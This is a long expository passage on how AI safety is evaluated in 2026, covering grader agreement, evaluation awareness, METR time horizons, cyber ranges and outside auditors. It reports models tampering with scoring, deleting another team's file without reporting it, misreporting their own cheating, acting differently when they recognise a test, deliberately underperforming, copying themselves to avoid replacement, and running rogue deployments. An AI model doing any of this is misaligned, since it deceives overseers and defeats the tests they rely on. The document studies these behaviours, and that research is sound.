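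Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that models' answers to questionnaires are poor evidence about agents, which are models equipped with software tools that let them act over many steps. Their example is an AI company's internal model that is due for replacement. A questionnaire would explain that the model could secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced, and ask whether it would. An agent would instead receive a stream of office messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, along with a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and would have to work out for itself that the email mattered.

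The agent would also have far more options than "yes" and "no". It could see the result of each action and adjust its plan, and it might have a memory and written reasoning, which the questionnaire did not involve. For the questionnaire to be valid, the model would have to behave the same way despite all these differences.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when working as agents. In another experiment they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary and the question open. That is fair, because most of these experiments compare two kinds of behaviour and do not check a model's predictions about itself. A more direct test would ask a model what it would do in a dilemma, also present that dilemma during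 a task, and count how often the answer matched the action.

### Experts who disagree about the same answer

Recognising a refusal is fairly easy, but deciding whether a reply to a suicidal person is safe takes judgment. Testers therefore often ask experts to grade such replies. If the experts disagree, the score depends on which of them did the grading.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveys 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related methods, and finds that 26 report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The correction matters a good deal for figures such as the 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, and so agree 68% of the time. Agreement of 74% would then be only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, though OpenAI's actual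 approval rates could make that fraction higher or lower. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, and five of them involved no grading, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

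ICC = *V*(answers) / [*V*(answers) + *V*(graders) + *V*(other)]

Here *V* stands for variance, a measure of spread. *V*(graders) is the part caused by some graders being stricter than others, and *V*(other) is the rest. An ICC of 1 means that graders give identical ratings, while an ICC near 0 means that the ratings are almost no help in telling which answers are better.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which Caban cites, found little agreement among three psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies. Their intraclass correlations (ICCs), a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The researchers wrote mental-health messages that varied in severity and directness, and collected 360 replies from four models. After practising together with the grading rules for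 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

The range Caban cites covers those eight factors, only two of which concern harm. The ICC was 0.161 for the likelihood of harm and 0.186 for its severity. It was lowest, at 0.087, for whether the chatbot made its limits clear, and highest for "active listening". With all factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the replies.

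The psychiatrists' interviews explain much of the disagreement. One gave good marks for clear limits only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, so they gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. The average of a 4 and a 2 is 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's opinion. Disagreement was greater for replies about suicide than for replies about attention disorders.

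A low ICC does not always mean that graders are far apart, however. In this invented example, Grader B is always exactly one point stricter than Grader A:

| | Grader A's ratings | Grader B's ratings | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four varied answers** | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.77 |
| **Four similar answers** | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.40 |

The graders disagree by the same amount in both rows, but the ICC is lower in the second because the answers there differ less from one another. This may have lowered the ICCs for harm in the psychiatrists' study, where one psychiatrist's ratings averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm factors. The paper is inconsistent about whether a 5 means the least harm or the most. The effect cannot explain the dispute about limits, which was a real difference in standards.

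Adding graders would make scores more repeatable. If one grader has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar graders has a reliability of *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. For severity of harm, the average rating of three psychiatrists has a reliability of about 0.41, and a company would need 18 psychiatrists to reach 0.80, the level Caban proposes for decisions about release. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, reports a similar pattern. Single experts had a reliability (ICC) of only 0.20 to 0.26 on most outcomes, but the estimated reliability for a panel of 15 was about 0.8. Few companies will hire 18 psychiatrists for every update, and a stable average would still combine incompatible views of what a chatbot should do.

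Raters can agree more when they are asked a narrower question. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters read simulated conversations that ran over many days. They agreed well on when a chatbot first described the user's beliefs in clinical terms (ICC 0.84). Raters in the psychiatrists' study would probably have agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot said it was an AI. But a narrow question may leave out what people care about, and someone still has to decide whether a chatbot should say it is an AI.

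Companies increasingly use AI models as graders because they are fast and cheap. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four AI graders with human experts and found poor absolute agreement on safety and relevance, with intraclass correlation coefficients of 0.12 to 0.28.

Fully automatic scoring avoids disagreement but can be consistently wrong. Caban's example is a program that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", and so always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". In one popular benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

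### Models that can tell a test from real use

Even a well-designed test with reliable graders is valid only if the model behaves as it would in use. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Researchers usually measure whether a model can recognise a test by showing it transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which is which. They summarise the answers with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, using 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

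*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and adds newer ones. The 12 models it tested on 746 transcripts scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The transcripts differ from the earlier set, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress. All of these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

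The measurement also has validity problems. The score depends on which questions the researchers ask, and a set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. The score also depends on which model wrote the real transcripts. In one experiment, the models' answers pointed to a test about half the time even when the transcript came from real use, so a model that calls something a test may tend to give that answer regardless of the transcript. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models detect unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, and nobody has checked whether they do.

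Other researchers look for signs that a model knows it is being tested without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones. Some models also mention their suspicions in their written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluator Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the alignment of a Claude 4.6 model, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware, because it can recognise a test without saying so.

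A model that can recognise tests may score well because it behaves well generally, or only because it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of the situations it believed were real, but never in a test it recognised. If it recognised every test item, it would score as well as a harmless model, however many items the company used. If it recognised 80% of them, it would misbehave on about 2% of all items and have only a 13% chance of completing 100 items without a failure. A partly recognisable test therefore still provides evidence, but less than its length suggests.

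A model that recognises a test can also look less safe than it is, because it may take a reckless action if it thinks nothing in the test is real. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so a single awareness rate is a poor guide to how far a safety score is wrong. Evidence that a model recognised a test doesn't prove that it changed its behaviour. Showing that requires comparing the same model with and without the belief that it is being tested.

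### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test closer to agents' everyday work. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by three other OpenAI models and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

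Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

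In that example, deleting a colleague's file might be carelessness, while altering a score looks more like deception, and the two need different remedies. A single rate for both is useful to a customer who wants to know how often an agent will do something unacceptable, but less useful for judging whether the agent is deceptive.

The tracker's large differences in score are more reliable than its small ones. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could depend on a few runs. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

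The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that four named models cheated at rates of 9.1% to 14.1% in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, over 475 runs each. The tests covered cybersecurity, and cheating meant taking a shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. The models and tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the lower rates in December do not show that models became more honest. The institute also found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

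The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the concern to higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, since an agent that ignores a boundary around a shared folder may ignore others. But it is another inference from test results to real-world behavior, and it needs its own evidence. An agent might be more careful when the stakes are obvious, or cheat more when the task is harder.

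### Proposals for better tests

Several of the proposed fixes involve writing out each step from concept to claim and giving evidence for it. Bean and colleagues' checklist says that a benchmark's authors should define the concept and say what they have left out, choose questions that represent the whole subject, and check that unrelated difficulties, such as an awkward answer format, do not affect the score. Yu and colleagues also recommend that authors list the risks their test does not cover. Only 34% of the safety benchmarks included such a list.

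Reporting uncertainty takes even less work. If the 475 runs in the British tests were independent, a cheating rate near 12% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The data could not then show a real difference between the model that cheated in 11.4% of runs and the one that cheated in 12.6%, though a reader who saw only the two rates might assume there was one. For human grading, Caban wants authors to routinely report how well graders agree. If experts cannot agree, he advises specifying the concept better rather than accepting a lower standard. Jafari and colleagues doubt that better specification will always be enough, and would preserve the experts' separate judgments instead of averaging them.

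More realistic tests would address both the gap between what models say and what they do, and the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Such tests take a lot of work, because someone has to build a convincing office or computer network and then work out what an agent did in it. Until they are common, Li and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

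*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, is more concerned with institutions:

1. Balance common standards with adaptation to different languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test systems throughout their life, including after release.
3. Build a supporting profession, with qualified examiners and clear ways to explain results.
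4. Fit the tests to each company's role, since a firm that builds a product on someone else's model faces different risks from the model's developer.
5. Develop the tests through an efficient process that people trust, with contributions from many countries and groups.

These steps would make it easier to adopt good tests, but none of them provides a way to tell whether a test is valid. A common standard could do harm if governments chose a poor benchmark and companies trained their models to pass it.

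European researchers have asked how much testing a regulator can fairly demand. European Union law requires official measures to be proportionate, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to AI. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They would first ask whether a test is informative enough to be worth requiring, which depends on four qualities:

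- it is realistic;
- it is sensitive enough to detect changes in ability;
- it is specific to the risk in question;
- it is rigorous.

A regulator should then choose the least burdensome of equally effective tests, and weigh the information it provides against its cost.

In practice, this means starting with cheap tests. One cybersecurity test gives a model the section of code that contains a flaw. If the model still can't find the flaw, it is unlikely to find one in a whole program, and the regulator may need nothing further. If it succeeds, the result is only weak evidence about real attacks, so the regulator moves on to harder and more realistic tests. This is a sensible way to spend limited time before a launch, but it works only if the model is trying, because a model that recognised the first test and deliberately did badly would never reach the harder ones. Mougan and colleagues also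 acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for comparing how informative two tests are.

Much of this work need not delay a launch, because a company can define its concepts, train its graders and measure their agreement using older models while the new one is still in training. A company that starts validating its tests only when a model is finished creates much of its own time pressure. Some checks would still have to wait for the new model, because Jafari and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement varied between models.

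### What imperfect tests can still do

None of these critics wants companies to stop testing. Yu and colleagues say benchmarks can reveal vulnerabilities and have helped the field, and Caban says evaluating agents is not worthless.

A safety test needs much less validity to find a fault than to rule one out. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in a simulated crisis, the company knows the chatbot can give such advice, even if the simulation was crude and the experts disagree about milder cases. The company can then fix the fault or delay the launch. A clean result supports a release only if the questions, the grading and the model's behaviour under test were all close enough to reality.

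Tests can also rank models correctly without measuring any of them accurately, just as a bathroom scale that always reads heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. The AI graders of mental-health replies give some support for this. For empathy and helpfulness, they put replies in much the same order as the human experts did, with ICCs of 0.73 to 0.91, but agreed less well on the actual ratings. For safety and relevance, the ICCs for order ranged from 0.26 to 0.73.

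A ranking of models is reliable only when the test error is about the same for every model, and evaluation awareness may break that condition. If newer models recognise tests more often, and behave better when they do, a new model can outscore its predecessor without being any safer in use. Before a launch, a company is most likely to compare those two models. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough to release, which requires an estimate of how often it will fail and how badly.

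## Ruling out dangerous abilities when models pass the tests, 2026

A company can't wait for major cyberattacks to happen before finding out whether its model could help someone carry one out. For the most severe dangers, safety frameworks therefore rely on the argument that if a model can't do the dangerous thing, it matters much less who uses it or how it tends to behave. This argument was fairly convincing while models failed hard tests, but in 2026 the leading models began to pass them.

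### An argument that needs the model to fail

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the reasoning behind the main companies' frameworks. With a cyberattack as the example, it goes like this:

1. Name a threat, such as a model breaking into a power company's network without human help.
2. Design stand-in tasks that are easier and safer to run, such as breaking into a small practice network.
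3. Try hard to get the model to do them.
4. If it succeeds, hold back the release or stop training until the risk is dealt with. If it fails, conclude that the real threat is out of its reach.

If a model fails a test that is easier than a dangerous task, evaluators can infer that it can't do the task, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Once the model passes, it may or may not be able to do the dangerous task, and the test no longer helps evaluators find out.

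As a hypothetical example, suppose that one new model in ten has the dangerous ability and that every such model passes the stand-in test. How strongly a pass indicates the ability then depends on how many harmless models also pass.

| | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| **20% of harmless models pass** | 0% | 36% |
| **90% of harmless models pass** | 0% | 11% |

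A fail is equally reassuring on both tests. A pass on the harder test is a real warning, although the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The easier test is what researchers call saturated, because a pass raises the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 11%.

Even when a model fails a test, the reassurance depends on assumptions. In their paper, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, ask whether the testers have thought of every serious threat, whether the dangerous task requires the stand-in ability, and whether the testers drew out everything the model could do. If testers miss the ability in one dangerous model in five, a model that fails the harder test still has a 3% chance of being dangerous, instead of zero.

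Barnett and Thiergart think companies could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since experts can study what human attackers do and need. They see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would take, or deliberately do badly on the test. They want companies to publish their assumptions for outside experts to review, and regulators to halt development where the assumptions don't hold "with very high probability". By their own account, several assumptions cannot meet that standard, so the halt would apply to most frontier development. Publishing the assumptions is a much smaller demand, and would be useful even to people who reject the halt.

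When a model passes, a company can look for a harder test, use another kind of evidence, or assume the worst and add safeguards. OpenAI did the last of these with its Astra model before release. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, and it expanded the testing of its safeguards. That wording accurately describes what a pass means. It also makes the safety case depend less on what the model can do and more on how well the safeguards work, which is harder to test.

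### How METR measures a time horizon

One remedy for saturation is a scale that doesn't stop at 100%. The best-known attempt comes from METR, the nonprofit that tested o1 and o3 for OpenAI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model is usually several times faster.

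METR chose human time because it predicts success well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, explains that agents tend to fail more at stringing many actions together than at any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation in four stages.

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.

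**Success rates.** The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run programs and see the results. Reviewers check the runs for cheating.

**The curve.** METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

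When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half whatever the value of *b*, so the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

With a horizon of four hours and *b* equal to 1, chosen here for simplicity, the curve gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

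The same model has an "80% horizon" of only one hour. That figure matters more to anyone planning to rely on the model, but an attacker who can try ten times may accept a low success rate.

METR then estimates how far chance could have moved the result. It repeatedly resamples the tasks and runs, fits a new curve each time, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons. The top of that range serves as an upper bound on the model's ability, though only for tasks like those in the suite.

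Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR counts a task as two hours long if it would take a new hire two hours, not someone who already knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

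### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing hard tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The previous leader, Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about five hours, so Opus 4.6 was hardly an improvement at the low end of the interval. At the high end, it could succeed half the time at work that takes a person more than a week and a half.

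The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the suite's tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its success rate drops. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Suppose a model attempts five 16-hour tasks, each once, and completes three. Under the simple curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 43% chance of completing each task, and a model with a 60-hour horizon has a 79% chance. The 12-hour model would complete exactly three 26% of the time and the 60-hour model 22% of the time, so the result barely helps distinguish them. With 50 such tasks, the 12-hour model would complete about 21 and the 60-hour model about 39, and the two would rarely get similar scores by chance.

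Running the same five tasks more often would help less than it seems, because a model that fails a particular task once often fails it every time. METR needs more long tasks, and those are expensive. For 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each, the sum is

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours.

That is 80 working weeks of specialist time. At an assumed $300 an hour, it would cost $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks or of failed attempts. Dividing the work among 20 people would shorten the calendar time, but it would require finding 20 specialists who can each spare a month.

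The suite might not stay useful for long, either. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest figure attributed to METR, they would grow from 12 hours to 32 in about five months. If a team took half a year to build the tasks, the newest model might already be able to complete half of them by the time the team finished.

### From 16 hours to a working week

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it noted that the latest models already failed relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026). Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called even the larger suite "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

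With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR could not give a figure it trusted at all, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports three results from the same runs:

| How METR scored the cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of them robust. Adding more tasks would not settle this, since the dispute is about how to interpret a run in which the model cheated. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model could not do the task, when it may have found an easier way to get the points. Leaving it out assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. For an upper bound, the cautious choice is to count it as a success, but that gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and a bound that high rules out very little.

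On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

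METR's current position, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), is that models are quickly getting better at AI research while their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The researchers also tried tasks that a program can't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models therefore still fail some tests, but these tests depend on human judges, who don't always agree, and it isn't clear which dangerous acts require the ability to grade philosophical arguments.

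In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an outside check of the scale, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

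*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single point on it, but a safety framework has to make decisions about single models.

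A different complaint is that the horizons are far too long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates horizons from other benchmark scores and compares them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the work their models do inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap comes from comparing estimates for tidy tasks with measurements on untidy work. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

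Naam's comparison is good evidence that a long horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an intruder quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked, as a model does in METR's tidy tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June reports that agents did work that takes experts days or weeks where progress was easy to check, including finding security flaws. They were much weaker where the work required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to anticipate an opponent.

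### Asking 16 researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had used automated tests to show that earlier models fell short of it. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do that job. They said no, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

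The survey has merits because its respondents knew the job and used the model every day for that kind of work, which no benchmark reproduces. They could also consider things that are hard to score, such as whether the model can identify pointless experiments.

The answers of 16 researchers are weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the model could do the job and each researcher had an even chance of noticing. If they judged independently, the chance that all 16 would miss it would be one in 65,536. If they all used the model with the same tools and habits, and those limited its performance, their answers would amount to a single judgment with an even chance of being wrong. The true chance is probably somewhere between the two, but nobody has measured it.

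The researchers also had a stake in the answer. A "yes" would have brought stricter requirements for a product their employer wanted to sell, and employees commonly own shares. There is no sign that this changed anyone's answer, and people who join Anthropic because they worry about AI might be more inclined to say "yes". But outsiders can't check the answers for bias, whereas anyone with access to the model can rerun a benchmark.

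A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how close the model is, since a researcher might answer no whether the model can do a tenth of the job or nine tenths. Anthropic could have measured a trend by asking staff, for each new model, what share of a new colleague's tasks it could complete. It could also have included outside researchers, or asked staff for predictions to check a few months later.

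A survey like this is reasonable evidence that a model is not obviously past the threshold. But it provides only a weak upper bound on the model's abilities, and the bound is weakest near the threshold, where the company most needs one.

### Trials with people, and why they arrive late

An uplift study compares how people perform a task with and without AI help. The task is close to the real work, so researchers can measure the effect instead of inferring it from stand-in tasks.

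METR ran a well-known randomized trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That last finding bears on the Anthropic survey, because skilled people who had just done the work misjudged whether AI had helped them, as well as how much. The survey's question of whether AI could replace a junior colleague is different from whether it saved time, and in 2025 people overrated the AI. Still, the trial is a reason not to treat users' impressions as measurements.

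METR began a follow-up with newer models. Developers appear to work faster with these, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five faster jobs out of the study, the measured saving on the remaining seven is only 14%.

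Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long each job took. If three jobs run side by side and all finish after two hours, each took two hours by the clock, but the developer finished three jobs in that time. METR is looking at other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave behind.

The missing work probably makes AI look less useful than it is, which is a problem when the goal is an upper bound. This underestimate is likely to grow as models improve, because people will be less willing to work without them.

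One trial in biology is closer to the dangers named in the frameworks. In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomised study of 153 novices who spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had leading chatbots from mid-2025. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

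These percentages amount to only four or five people in each group, so the result does not rule out chatbots roughly doubling the success rate. But it is a useful check on the written tests, because it shows that passing a stand-in test can be weak evidence of danger. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problem-solving. Someone who saw only that score might have expected novices with chatbots to do far better than they did.

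The chatbots in the study were at least half a year old by the time the biology results came out. By comparison, Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Researchers have to recruit people, get approval, find laboratory space, let the participants work for weeks, and analyse the results. Automation can shorten the analysis, but novices still need time to learn and cells need time to grow. A company can either delay each release by several months to wait for such a trial or rely on evidence about an older model.

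Late trials can still be valuable if researchers use them to check faster tests. If researchers gave the same written tests to the models in a series of trials, they would learn what score corresponds to a real difference in the laboratory, though that relationship might not hold for each new generation of models.

### Bounding the danger without a single decisive test

METR's *Progress Report* for March to June describes another way to replace a failed test, by combining many weaker kinds of evidence. For a study of AI agents inside four companies, METR used several benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information about how the companies used their agents, and what people had and had not seen the agents do elsewhere.

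METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. This kind of upper bound depends on specific weaknesses in the agents, such as poor judgment about opponents, and on what the companies could do in response, so it can hold even if the agents program well.

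Much of the reasoning depends on judgment, so another team with the same evidence might reach a different conclusion. The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

Models have overtaken the tests most visibly in cybersecurity. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

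AISI then built harder networks, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could independently find and use a route through a realistic company network.

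AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would put the true success rate on this network above 78%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

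AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The test used a single network that nobody was defending, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These are good reasons not to assume that the models would do as well against a real company with an alert security team.

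Even so, the argument fails. Until the Astra models, a company could have cited Zero Energy as something its best model could not do. AISI regards the new result as support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

Frameworks also test for early signs of an ability before the dangerous version arrives. Barnett and Thiergart objected in 2024 that nobody could show these signs would appear early enough to act on. In this case there was some warning, since a model beat the easier network about eight months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. But the forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier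 projections*. A company that planned its safeguards around the earlier figure would have expected progress to take about 1.7 times as long as the later figure implies.

Models still fail some tests. The security company Irregular gives models problems on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any in the "Elite" tier. Such failures are still grounds for ruling out a dangerous ability, provided that the testers drew out the model's best performance and that a serious attack would need Elite skills. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy suggests that some serious attacks may not need them.

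## Outside evaluators and incidents before release, 2026

A developer has a product to sell, so its finding that a model is safe enough to release is more convincing if someone else has checked it. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its claims about risk.

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on how long it has the model, which version it gets, how heavily it can use that version, what the company reveals about its own work, and whether the evaluator may publish the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that most outside assessments use only public information and products anyone can try. Developers who offer more access or information do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence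 the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### Days of testing on a shared connection

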